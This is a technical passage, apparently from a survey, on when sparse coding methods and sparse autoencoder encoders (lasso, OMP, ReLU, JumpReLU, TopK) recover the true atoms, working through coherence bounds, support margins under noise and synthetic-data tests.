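The optimality conditions for the lasso tell us exactly when it finds the true support. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has the right support S with the right signs s. Its residual is then λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s, and an inactive atom dⱼ stays out only if its correlation with this residual is at most λ in absolute value. Let cⱼ be the coefficients of the best least-squares approximation of dⱼ by the active atoms. The requirement becomes

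|cⱼ·s| ≤ 1 for every inactive atom j.

This condition doesn't depend on λ or the size of the true coefficients. If an inactive atom violates it, the lasso can't recover this support and these signs at any penalty strength, even from noiseless data.

The *irrepresentable condition* covers all sign patterns by requiring that the absolute values in cⱼ add up to less than 1 for every inactive atom. This limits how well the active atoms can reproduce any inactive one. In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright (2006) requires the sum to be at most 1 − γ for some positive γ, and notes that several earlier lasso papers used conditions of this form.

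In the four-atom dictionary, the best approximation of atom 3 is 2/3 of atom 1 plus 2/3 of atom 2. These coefficients sum to 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the lasso can't recover atoms 1 and 2 when both are active with positive coefficients. This explains why the lasso still used atoms 3 and 4 at (4.1, 3.9, 0). If the true support is atoms 3 and 4, the coefficients that best approximate atom 1 are 0.375 and 0.375, which sum to 0.75, and the condition holds. It also holds for atoms 1 and 2 when their coefficients have opposite signs, since 2/3 − 2/3 is zero, so whether the lasso can recover this pair depends on the signs.

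Checking the condition requires knowing S, but low coherence guarantees it for every S of size k. An inactive atom's overlaps with k active atoms add up to at most kμ, and correcting for the overlaps among the active atoms multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The result is below 1 whenever

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

This is also the classical exact-recovery condition for OMP. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Chi and Calderbank, 2012) reports that when it holds, OMP recovers every code with k active atoms from noiseless data, and that the condition is sharp, meaning no weaker bound on μ alone is enough for all dictionaries.

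A finer version of the condition replaces kμ with the *cumulative coherence* μ₁(k), the largest total overlap between one atom and k others, and requires μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this version to SAE dictionaries. It is easier to satisfy if most atoms overlap little, but a single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 still violates it for any k above 1.

### A guarantee with bounded noise

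Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad also state a theorem for noisy data, based on work by Joel Tropp. If k < 1/(3μ), the noise has length at most ε, and λ = 2ε, then the lasso solution is unique, contains no false atoms, and has coefficients that each differ from the true one by less than (3 + √(3/2))ε, or about 4.22ε. Tropp considered only true coefficients of 0, 1 and −1, but Ben-Haim and colleagues note that his analysis holds for any values.

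The constants follow from the irrepresentable condition. If kμ is below 1/3, the absolute values in cⱼ add up to less than (1/3)/(2/3), or one half. The penalty then gives an inactive atom a correlation of less than λ/2 with the residual, and the noise adds at most ε. With λ = 2ε the total stays below λ, so the atom stays inactive. The penalty moves each active coefficient by at most 3λ/2 = 3ε and the noise moves it by at most √(3/2)ε, so most of the permitted error comes from the penalty.

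The error in each coefficient is below 4.22ε, so every atom whose true coefficient is at least 4.22ε in absolute value stays in the support. Atoms with smaller coefficients may drop out. If all the true coefficients are that large, the lasso finds S exactly. A noiseless activation then keeps its support under any shift of length up to ε, so its margin is at least λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the support stays the same under shifts of up to 0.05 if every active coefficient is at least 0.21 in absolute value.

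Trained SAEs are far from meeting these requirements. Nelson and colleagues train a TopK SAE with k = 40 on the language model Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1, and report a squared reconstruction error of 0.166. The unexplained part of an activation therefore has a length of about 0.41. If we treat it as noise, the theorem's guarantee covers only coefficients above 1.7. Forty nearly perpendicular atoms that account for the explained part would have coefficients of around 0.14, so the guarantee would cover none of them, however low the coherence.

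Ben-Haim and colleagues argue that the guarantee is weak because it covers worst-case noise, not because of the lasso. The worst noise lies entirely in the space that the true atoms span, where even an "oracle" that knows S can't remove any of it. Random noise has only about k/n of its energy in that space, or 5% for 40 atoms in 768 coordinates. An error of length 0.41 spread evenly over 768 coordinates is only about 0.015 per coordinate, a tenth of a typical coefficient. We can't assume that a trained SAE's error is random in this way, but the comparison shows how much of the guarantee's weakness comes from covering the worst case.

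### The numbers for 768 coordinates and 4,096 atoms

Nelson and colleagues' SAE has n = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40. We can rule out the classical condition at this size without looking at the dictionary, because a dictionary with more atoms than coordinates can't have arbitrarily low coherence. The *Welch bound* gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

*Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) derives the lower bound on μ from the m × m matrix of all inner products between atoms. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to m, because every atom has length 1, and at most n of them are non-zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares add up to at least m²/n. This sum of squares also equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is m from the diagonal plus at most m(m − 1)μ² from the rest. So m + m(m − 1)μ² is at least m²/n, and solving for μ gives the bound.

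For this SAE, the bound is 0.0325. The classical condition then requires 2k − 1 to be less than 30.7, so it covers at most 15 active atoms, and Tropp's condition covers at most 10. For the classical condition to cover 40, the coherence would have to be below 1/79, or 0.0127, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 coordinates.

These figures assume the best possible dictionary. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dictionary attains the Welch bound only if it is an *equiangular tight frame*, in which every pair of atoms has the same absolute cosine and the atoms cover all directions evenly. Random atoms do much worse. With 8.4 million pairs, some are bound to be fairly similar, and the largest cosine is typically around 0.19, so the classical condition covers at most three active atoms.

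Shi and colleagues point out that a proof based on coherence can guarantee recovery only for k up to order √n, while one based on restricted isometry can guarantee it for larger k. They also note that the limits of coherence-based proofs do not apply to every recovery method. Proofs based on restricted isometry give the k log(m/k) scaling from the first section. Here k log(m/k) is 185, but whether 768 coordinates suffice depends on the constant that multiplies it.

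The version for OMP that Chi and Calderbank cite cannot apply to a dictionary of this size. It requires δ for k + 1 atoms to be below 1/(3√k), which is 0.053 for k = 40. Averaging the Welch argument over all groups of 41 atoms shows that every dictionary of this size has some group with δ of at least 0.2.

### Typical codes are easier than the worst ones

The worst-case conditions have to cover the support and signs for which all the overlaps add up. In a random dictionary, most of them cancel. With no noise, an inactive atom's correlation with the lasso residual behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation λ√(k/(n − k − 1)). It grows with √k, whereas the worst case grows with k. The largest of m − k such variables is about √(2 log(m − k)) standard deviations. For this to stay below λ, we need

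n > 2k log(m − k) + k + 1,

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the threshold that Wainwright proves for the lasso. With more coordinates than this, the probability of recovering the support and all the signs tends to 1, and with fewer it tends to 0. For m = 4,096 and k = 40 the threshold is about 706, so 768 coordinates are just enough. They would suffice for up to 43 active atoms. (The abstract of the paper omits the factor k in front of the logarithm, which would give 58 coordinates. The theorem includes it.)

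The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The entries of the dictionary are independent Gaussian variables, drawn without regard to the true code. Wainwright's atoms have length of about √n, but rescaling them to length 1 only rescales the coefficients.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates.
- The sizes k, n − k and m − k all grow without limit, so the theorem gives no exact probability for any particular size.
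- The smallest true coefficient is much larger than λ, and λ is much larger than the noise per coordinate times √log(m − k). "Much larger" means that the ratio grows without limit along with the sizes.

Wainwright also covers dictionaries with correlated atoms, for which there are two thresholds instead of one. Recovery is certain to fail below the lower threshold and certain to succeed above the upper one. The upper threshold grows as 1/γ² when γ, the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds, is small.

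Being just inside the threshold leaves little margin at finite sizes. The Gaussian estimate gives roughly an 8% chance that at least one of the 4,056 inactive atoms enters the support, even without noise. When they all stay out, the closest one typically has a correlation of around 0.9λ, just below the λ at which it would enter, so a small shift in an unlucky direction can change a correct support. Wainwright's simulations, with up to 512 atoms and 200 trials per point, also show the success rate rising steeply around the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

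The worst-case conditions already seemed too strict in practice. *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (2008) notes that the lasso works very well when k far exceeds 1/μ, although proofs at the time assumed that k was only a fraction of 1/μ. The paper analyzes typical codes for a given dictionary instead of the worst case. It still assumes that the dictionary is not too coherent, because otherwise the lasso can fail even on typical codes.

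Chi and Calderbank take the same approach to OMP. They prove that it recovers most supports with k up to order n/log m, but they require μ ≤ 1/(240 log m). For 4,096 atoms that is 0.0005, about 65 times below the Welch bound. At the same overcompleteness, a dictionary would need at least about 15 million coordinates to meet the requirement. The theorem explains why typical codes are easier to recover, but we can't use it to certify an SAE. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for one-step encoders, where k can reach order √n for all supports and order n/log m for random ones.

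### Width and near-duplicates

One might expect a wider dictionary to be much worse. The Welch bound does rise with m, but it can never exceed 1/√n, which is 0.0361 for 768 coordinates. Once m is several times n, it is already close to that limit:

| Atoms m | Lowest possible μ | Largest k the classical condition can cover | Largest k within the threshold for random dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
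| 1,536 | 0.0255 | 20 | 49 |
| 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 43 |
| 12,288 | 0.0349 | 14 | 38 |
| 98,304 | 0.0359 | 14 | 31 |

Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 98,304 atoms raises the bound by about 10%. The coherence of a random dictionary rises from about 0.19 to 0.23, and the average-case limit on k falls by about a quarter. The guarantees therefore weaken only logarithmically as the dictionary gets wider. Yeung's dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 12,288 atoms and k = 32, would still be within the threshold if its atoms were random.

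Training can produce pairs of atoms that are far more similar than random atoms would be. Suppose that an active atom has an inactive near-duplicate with cosine 0.97 and that the other 39 active atoms are random. The active twin alone gives the near-duplicate a correlation of 0.97λ with the residual. The other active atoms add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.056λ. The total exceeds λ in about 30% of cases, and the near-duplicate then enters the code even though the data contain no noise. An unrelated inactive atom has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of entering. Giving six active atoms such a near-duplicate increases the expected number of wrongly included atoms by about as much as enlarging the random dictionary from 4,096 to 98,304 atoms.

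### Whether trained dictionaries meet the conditions

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measures the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. These cosines are much higher than for random atoms. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. This puts μ close to 1, so the classical condition covers only codes with a single active atom. The paper finds no large share of extremely similar pairs in Gemma Scope, but for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful share of latents has a very similar neighbour.

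Coherence can also approach 1 when two atoms point in nearly opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports pairs of latents whose atoms and encoder rows both have cosines close to −1. A lasso that allows negative coefficients can use either atom of such a pair. But most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, and then the pair does little harm. If one atom is active, its correlation with the residual is λ, and the opposite atom's is about −λ, far below the λ it needs to enter. Since μ ignores signs, it is as high for this pair as for two nearly identical atoms.

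In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train an SAE with 2,048 latents on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They use it to find directions for behaviours such as reflection (checking earlier steps) and backtracking (switching to a new approach). Their theorem states that SAE training recovers the true atoms if μ < 1 and k < c/μ for a universal constant c, and if the noise and the smallest coefficient also meet certain conditions. They measure the largest cosine (μ) and the number of active atoms (k), and conclude that both are within bounds.

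This is weak evidence because μ < 1 holds for every dictionary without exactly parallel atoms, and the paper never gives c a value, so there is no number to compare k with. The proof requires the classical condition, (2k − 1)μ < 1. One step also treats the smallest active coefficient as if it were the largest, and so underestimates the interference from atoms with large coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues also measure the learned dictionary, whereas the theorem is about the true one. They justify this by the low reconstruction error, but good reconstruction doesn't identify the atoms, as the two codes for (4, 4, 0) showed. In their experiments, adding or removing the learned directions changes how often the model reflects. This is evidence that the directions matter in the model, but it doesn't depend on the theorem or support its assumptions.

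Nelson and colleagues are more cautious and call it "poorly understood" whether SAEs learn dictionaries with identifiable codes. They take groups of atoms that the encoder ranks highly together and measure how far the atoms in each group are from perpendicular, using the average squared distance of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues from 1. This average is 0.183 for their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.10 for random atoms. The learned atoms in these groups therefore overlap more than random ones, though they acknowledge that the average doesn't certify restricted isometry.

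Failing one of these sufficient conditions doesn't show that the codes are wrong or unstable. Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data provide a counterexample at the size discussed here, with 4,096 random atoms, 768 coordinates and k = 40. The coherence guarantee for such a dictionary covers at most three active atoms. Yet when they train their best SAE variant twice and run OMP on the two learned dictionaries, the supports have an IoU of 0.997, and the SAEs' reconstruction error is close to zero. Such agreement would be hard to explain if OMP regularly chose wrong atoms.

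The test is favourable, though, because it has no noise and no small coefficients that could easily be missed. The 40 active coefficients are the largest of 4,096 Gaussian draws, so nearly all lie between 2.6 and 4 in absolute value.

A high μ is also a poor measure of how many codes are at risk. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) warns that μ can mislead when most inner products are small. In the extreme case, a single near-duplicate pair among thousands of atoms can make μ nearly 1 while affecting only the activations that use either atom.

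The condition |cⱼ·s| ≤ 1 is more informative, because a violation proves that the lasso fails on that support with those signs. Nobody knows the true supports in a language model, but we can treat an SAE's code as the true one and check whether the lasso would recover it from its reconstruction. The check requires solving one small system of equations per activation and comparing the result with every inactive atom. If many codes fail, the lasso and the SAE would describe the same activations with different atoms, even without noise. Passing the check would not show that the network uses those atoms.

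## How ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders respond to a small shift

An SAE encoder computes the pre-activations a = Wx + b and applies a fixed rule to them, rather than solving an optimisation problem. We can therefore calculate the exact margin of any activation from the encoder's weights, without assuming anything about coherence or how the activation arose.

### The distance to the nearest change of support

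Write wᵢ for the encoder row of latent i. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, the latent is active when aᵢ exceeds a threshold θᵢ, which is zero for ReLU. A shift v changes aᵢ by wᵢ·v. This is at most ‖wᵢ‖‖v‖ in absolute value, and it reaches that size when v is parallel to the row. The shortest shift that brings aᵢ to its threshold therefore has length |aᵢ − θᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖. The support changes as soon as any latent crosses its threshold, so

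margin = min |aᵢ − θᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖ over all latents i.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves this formula for image classifiers built from ReLU layers. Dividing by row length is essential because multiplying a latent's row, offset and threshold by ten moves its pre-activation ten times further from the threshold without changing which activations switch it on.

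The proof also covers other ways of measuring a shift. If each coordinate moves by at most ν, as in rounding, the bound uses the sum of the absolute values of the row's entries instead of the row's length. For a row of length 1 with 768 entries, that sum is at most about 28, so rounding errors of up to 0.001 per coordinate change the pre-activation by at most 0.028.

A TopK encoder has no fixed threshold. Its support changes when an unselected latent j overtakes a selected latent i. A shift v changes the gap aᵢ − aⱼ by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·v, so

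margin = min (aᵢ − aⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over all selected i and unselected j.

With k = 1, this is the standard formula for how far an input must move before a linear classifier changes its label. A pair of latents with a larger gap can swap first if their encoder rows differ enough, so the first swap does not always involve the smallest selected pre-activation and the largest unselected one. Some TopK encoders also set negative pre-activations to zero. A selected latent can then also drop out when its pre-activation reaches zero, so the minimum must include aᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ for the selected latents.

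*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that all three encoders are affine functions of x while the support is fixed, and that the regions with a common support partition activation space, as they do for the lasso. The shapes of these regions differ between encoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls ReLU "absolute" because each latent depends only on its own score, and TopK "relative" because each latent also depends on the other latents' scores. A single hyperplane separates the activations that switch on a ReLU latent from those that don't. The activations that switch on a TopK latent can form several disconnected pieces.

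The regions for whole TopK supports are simpler, because TopK always selects the set of k latents with the largest total pre-activation. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that these regions form a *power diagram*. A power diagram divides space into cells around centres, like a map of nearest neighbours, but each centre also has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its cell.

The four-atom dictionary from the first section illustrates the formulas. If each encoder row equals its atom, the input x = (4, 4, 0) gives pre-activations of 4, 4, 5.33 and 5.33 without offsets.

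| Encoder | Active latents | Their coefficients | Margin | At the nearest wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 5.33, 5.33 | 4 | latent 1 or 2 fades to zero |
| ReLU, offset −5 | 3, 4 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | latent 3 or 4 fades to zero |
| JumpReLU, threshold 5 | 3, 4 | 5.33, 5.33 | 0.33 | latent 3 or 4 drops from 5 to zero |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 4 | 5.33, 5.33 | 1.63 | latent 1 or 2 replaces 3 or 4, at 4.67 |

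At this activation, two exact two-atom codes tie, and the lasso with λ = 0.1 changes its support after a shift of 0.035. The TopK encoder can tolerate a shift more than 40 times as large. Its coefficients of 5.33 are too large to rebuild x, but scaling every row by 9/16 corrects them to 3 without changing the margin. The encoder still selects latents 3 and 4 at (4.1, 3.9, 0), where the only exact two-atom code uses atoms 1 and 2. A fixed encoder can therefore be very stable where the best sparse code is ambiguous, and equally stable when it selects the wrong atoms.

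### What the code does at the wall

A JumpReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > θᵢ, or equivalently when wᵢ·x + (bᵢ − θᵢ) > 0. A ReLU latent with its offset lowered by θᵢ is therefore active on the same activations and has the same margin. The two differ only in the coefficient, which is aᵢ for JumpReLU and aᵢ − θᵢ for the shifted ReLU.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* because lowering a ReLU latent's offset removes false positives but also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features that are present. The jump itself has no effect on the support, so if a trained JumpReLU SAE keeps its supports better or worse than a trained ReLU SAE, the cause must be the encoder rows, offsets and thresholds that training produced.

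The jump does affect the code. Without it, as in a ReLU encoder, each coefficient enters and leaves at zero, so the code is continuous, like the lasso's. The code can move at most as fast as x times the largest singular value of the active encoder rows. For two active latents with unit rows and cosine similarity ρ, this value is √(1 + ρ), so the code never moves more than 1.41 times as fast as x. For the lasso, the limit is 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 10 at ρ = 0.99. The lasso's limit is higher because it has to divide the activation between near-duplicate latents, whereas a ReLU encoder computes each coefficient separately and the two move together.

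In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) tighten this kind of limit by leaving out rows that are certain to stay inactive. For typical ReLU classifiers, this makes the limit two to three times smaller than one that uses every row.

A JumpReLU coefficient jumps between zero and θᵢ when its pre-activation crosses the threshold θᵢ. Since each atom has length 1, the reconstruction also jumps by θᵢ, however small the shift that causes the crossing. In a TopK swap, the two latents have the same pre-activation c when they change places. One coefficient falls from c to zero and the other rises from zero to c, so the code jumps by √2·c. The reconstruction jumps by c‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖, which is small only if the two atoms are similar.

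In the earlier example, two atoms have cosine ρ = 0.99 and x equals the first. A TopK encoder with k = 1 and rows equal to the atoms has a margin of √((1 − ρ)/2), or 0.071, which is ten times the lasso's 0.007 at λ = 0.1. But when the lasso's second atom enters, its coefficient starts at zero, whereas the TopK encoder replaces a coefficient of 0.995 on the first atom with the same coefficient on the second. The TopK code therefore jumps by 1.41, though the reconstruction jumps by only 0.14 because the atoms are so similar.

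*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses these jumps to defend image classifiers against attackers who follow the gradient to find a damaging change to the input. It replaces ReLU with TopK throughout the classifier. The gradient is undefined where one unit replaces another in the support, and the jump there is larger when a smaller fraction of units is active. The TopK classifiers resist such attacks better than ReLU classifiers, but the defence relies on supports that change easily, so this result is not evidence that TopK supports are stable.

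With 32 active latents, one extra ReLU or JumpReLU latent lowers the IoU to 32/33, or 0.97. One TopK swap lowers it further, to 31/33, or 0.94, because each new latent replaces an active one. Bolik and colleagues note that a TopK SAE therefore can't simply add "yellow" latents to the latents for "shovel", even if the network represents a yellow shovel in exactly that way.

### BatchTopK and the other items in the batch

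*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the requirement that every activation have exactly k active latents. During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the Bk largest pre-activations across a batch of B activations, so some activations get more than k latents and others fewer.

The support of x then depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose k = 2, the batch contains two activations, and x has pre-activations 5, 3 and 1. If the other activation has 4, 0.5 and 0.2, the four largest values are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so all three latents are active on x. If the other activation has 6, 4 and 3.5 instead, only the first latent is active on x, even though x has not changed.

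If only x moves, two of its latents can swap after a shift of (aᵢ − aⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the same distance as in TopK. A latent of x can also swap with a latent of another activation. The other pre-activation stays fixed, so this takes a shift equal to the gap between the two pre-activations divided by the norm of the encoder row for x's latent. The margin is the smallest of these distances.

Bussmann and colleagues train on batches of 4,096 activations. With k = 32, the cutoff is the smallest of about 131,000 selected values, so replacing one activation should barely move it.

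After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, the average across batches of the smallest positive coefficient in each batch. The encoder is then a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the code for an activation no longer depends on the rest of the batch. The JumpReLU margin formula applies, and a latent can enter the code without forcing another out. The number of active latents still varies widely, from one to more than 80 in an example from Bussmann and colleagues.

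### How many latents flip under random noise

The margin describes the worst case, a shift directly toward the nearest boundary. Random noise instead changes every pre-activation a little. If every encoder row has length 1 and the noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s to each coordinate of x, each pre-activation changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s. The mean absolute change is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s.

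A latent whose pre-activation rises by e switches on if it was less than e below its threshold. If its pre-activation falls by e, it switches off if it was less than e above. For small e, the probability of either is about p·e, where p is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Adding this up over m latents gives

expected flips ≈ m × p × 0.8s.

The estimate doesn't require latents to flip independently, because expected values add even when the flips are dependent. If the rows have different lengths, each latent's noise must be multiplied by its row length. The same estimate works approximately for TopK, with the k-th largest pre-activation as the threshold, except that equal numbers of latents must enter and leave the active set.

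With the invented values p = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the formula gives about 6.5 flips for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 52 for one with 131,072. The second figure may overstate how much width destabilizes the code, because it assumes that the density at the threshold stays the same as the dictionary grows, so the number of active latents also grows eightfold. To keep that number fixed, a wider SAE must have a smaller fraction of its latents above the threshold, and it will usually have fewer pre-activations near the threshold too.

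If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, their density is 0.05 at a threshold of 2.04, which about 2.1% of the latents exceed.

| Latents m | Active latents k | Density at the threshold | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 340 | 0.05 | 6.5 |
| 131,072 | 2,720 | 0.05 | 52 |
| 131,072 | 340 | 0.0080 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.0062 | 0.8 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.0009 | 1.0 |

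With 340 active latents in both SAEs, the eightfold increase in width raises the number of flips by less than 30%. The 52 flips and the 6.5 flips both equal about 1.9% of the number of active latents. The rows with 32 active latents are more realistic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people to rate latents from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, of which around 20 to 150 were active on average, depending on the SAE.

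Xiao and colleagues prove that, for random weights and a fixed fraction of active units, the TopK regions become finer as the layer gets wider, so smaller shifts change the support. If we hold k fixed instead, the width cancels out of their condition, apart from a logarithm, and k must be at least of order n/β, where √β is the size of the shift relative to x, measured perpendicular to x. For small shifts this is far more than the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, so the theorem has no clear implications for an SAE with k = 32.

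The margin alone can be misleading. In the first row of the table, the pre-activation closest to its threshold is typically only about 0.0006 away, so noise almost always changes the support. But only about half of the 6.5 flips are active latents switching off, so about 99% of the active latents stay active. Muthukumar and Sulam handle this by calculating how far x can move before any of a chosen set of inactive units switches on. They can then leave out the few units closest to the threshold; the parameter s serves the same purpose in the lasso's encoder gap. In the same example, leaving out the ten closest inactive latents raises that distance from about 0.001 to about 0.013.

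Pre-activations in a trained SAE need not be Gaussian, but we can measure the density at the threshold directly by raising every threshold by a small amount t and counting how many fewer latents are active on average. This drop is about m·p·t. In the first row, raising the thresholds by 0.01 would switch off about 8.2 latents, and multiplying this by 0.8 gives the 6.5 flips.

JumpReLU training uses the same density. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient for each threshold is the density of pre-activations at that threshold times the difference between the latent's average reconstruction benefit there and the sparsity penalty λ. A threshold therefore stops moving when no pre-activations are near it or when the average benefit equals λ. In the second case, many pre-activations can remain close to the threshold, because the training objective doesn't reward a wider gap between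 them and the threshold.

Croce and colleagues train classifiers with a penalty for inputs that lie too close to a region boundary, which makes the regions much larger. The same penalty could be used with an SAE encoder, since the margin formula is the same, but it might make the reconstruction worse.

### Selecting all the atoms at once

To determine when a one-step encoder selects the right atoms, we again assume that x = Dz* + w, with k true atoms and noise w. Ben-Haim and colleagues analyse *thresholding*, which computes the inner product of x with every atom and selects the k largest in absolute value. A TopK encoder does the same if its rows equal its atoms and it has no offsets, except that it ignores large negative inner products.

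Let z_max and z_min be the largest and smallest absolute values of the true active coefficients, and suppose that the noise changes every inner product by less than τ. An inactive atom overlaps with each of the k active ones by at most μ, so its score is below kμz_max + τ. An active atom's score is above z_min − (k − 1)μz_max − τ. Thresholding is therefore certain to find the support if

z_min − (2k − 1)μ z_max ≥ 2τ.

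For OMP, the condition is

z_min − (2k − 1)μ z_min ≥ 2τ.

The second condition is weaker because OMP only has to find one correct atom at each step. The atom with the largest remaining coefficient is the easiest to find, and the interference is at most proportional to that coefficient. Until OMP has found all k atoms, at least one still has its full coefficient in the remainder, so the largest remaining coefficient is never below z_min.

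If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ per coordinate, we can set τ to σ√(2(1 + α) log m), where m is the number of atoms and a larger α makes τ more likely to be large enough for every atom. With 4,096 atoms and α = 1, τ is about 5.8σ, and that probability is above 99.99%.

Without noise, the OMP condition reduces to the classical condition (2k − 1)μ < 1. The guarantee for thresholding requires (2k − 1)μ to be at most z_min/z_max, so it covers fewer active atoms as the coefficients become more unequal. Ben-Haim and colleagues give an example with 1,024 atoms in 512 coordinates, a coherence of 0.044, seven active atoms, and coefficients between 0.1 and 1. In this example (2k − 1)μ is 0.57, so the guarantee for OMP holds if the noise is small enough. The guarantee for thresholding fails even without noise, because z_min/z_max is only 0.1. In this dictionary, OMP's guarantee can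 cover up to 11 active atoms, but with coefficients this unequal, the guarantee for thresholding covers only one. In their simulations on a smaller dictionary, the error of thresholding stops falling as the noise shrinks, while the error of OMP approaches that of the oracle.

A large coefficient can cause a TopK encoder to miss a small one. Let x = 10d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, and let an inactive atom d₃ have a cosine of 0.2 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. Atoms 1, 2 and 3 score 10, 1 and 2, so a TopK encoder with k = 2 selects atoms 1 and 3. OMP selects atom 1 first and subtracts 10d₁. This leaves d₂, on which atom 2 scores 1 and atom 3 scores 0, so OMP finds the right support. A JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for every atom also fails, because any threshold low enough to keep atom 2 also keeps atom 3.

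A TopK code can also be unstable because a change in one feature's hidden coefficient can change which other latents it keeps. If the coefficient of d₁ rises from 4 to 6, the score of atom 3 rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and passes that of atom 2, which stays at 1. The code then replaces latent 2 with latent 3. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses the term "rank interference" for cases like this, where a latent with a positive score drops out because others rank higher.

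Makhzani and Frey (2014), who trained early TopK autoencoders in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove almost the same condition, kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max), for noiseless data and positive coefficients. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the encoder finding the right support once training has converged doesn't show that the learned dictionary is sufficiently incoherent, as they argue it does. The condition also can't hold at the sizes of modern SAEs. For 4,096 atoms in 768 coordinates, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.0325, so kμ is at least 1.3 at k = 40, while z_min/(2z_max) is at most 0.5.

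In most SAEs, the encoder rows differ from the atoms, and this difference can remove some of the interference. In the example, using d₃ − 0.2d₁ as the row for latent 3 makes its score independent of d₁, and the TopK encoder then selects atoms 1 and 2. But a row with 768 entries can't cancel thousands of overlapping atoms at once, and for some dictionaries no one-step encoder recovers every code.

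This limit matters for a theorem about retraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. One is a "round trip" condition. If we build an activation Dz from a code z with k active latents, the encoder must return approximately z. It can't return every such code exactly if k is at least 2 and the dictionary is overcomplete. Each encoder row would need an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every other atom, which is possible only if the atoms are linearly independent. The theorem therefore depends on how close the approximation is, and codes that combine large and small coefficients are the hardest to return accurately.

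## Can a one-step encoder find the right atoms? A theorem and tests on synthetic data

Nobody knows the true code for a language model's activation, so when two methods give different supports, we can't tell which is wrong. With synthetic data we can, because the true codes are known. Researchers choose a dictionary D and sparse codes z*, compute the activations x = Dz*, and check whether a method recovers the original atoms and codes.

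The usual scores on real activations can't replace this check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding the atoms or the encoder rows at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

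Tests on synthetic data use three kinds of measure:

- *Code correlation* (usually called MCC) pairs each true atom with one latent, correlates their coefficients over many activations, and averages the absolute values. A score of 1 means that the codes are right apart from order and scale.
- *Atom cosine* is the average cosine similarity between the paired atoms.
- *Precision* is the share of active latents that should be active, and *recall* is the share of truly active atoms that the encoder finds. The F1 score combines the two.

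*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that code correlation alone can't show whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. An encoder that picks the wrong atoms from a good dictionary can score the same as one that partly makes up for a bad dictionary.

### Why no one-step encoder recovers every code

Three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other, divide the plane into three sectors. If codes can have at most two active atoms and no negative coefficients, every activation has only one possible code, which uses the two atoms on the edges of the sector it lies in. The code is therefore always recoverable.

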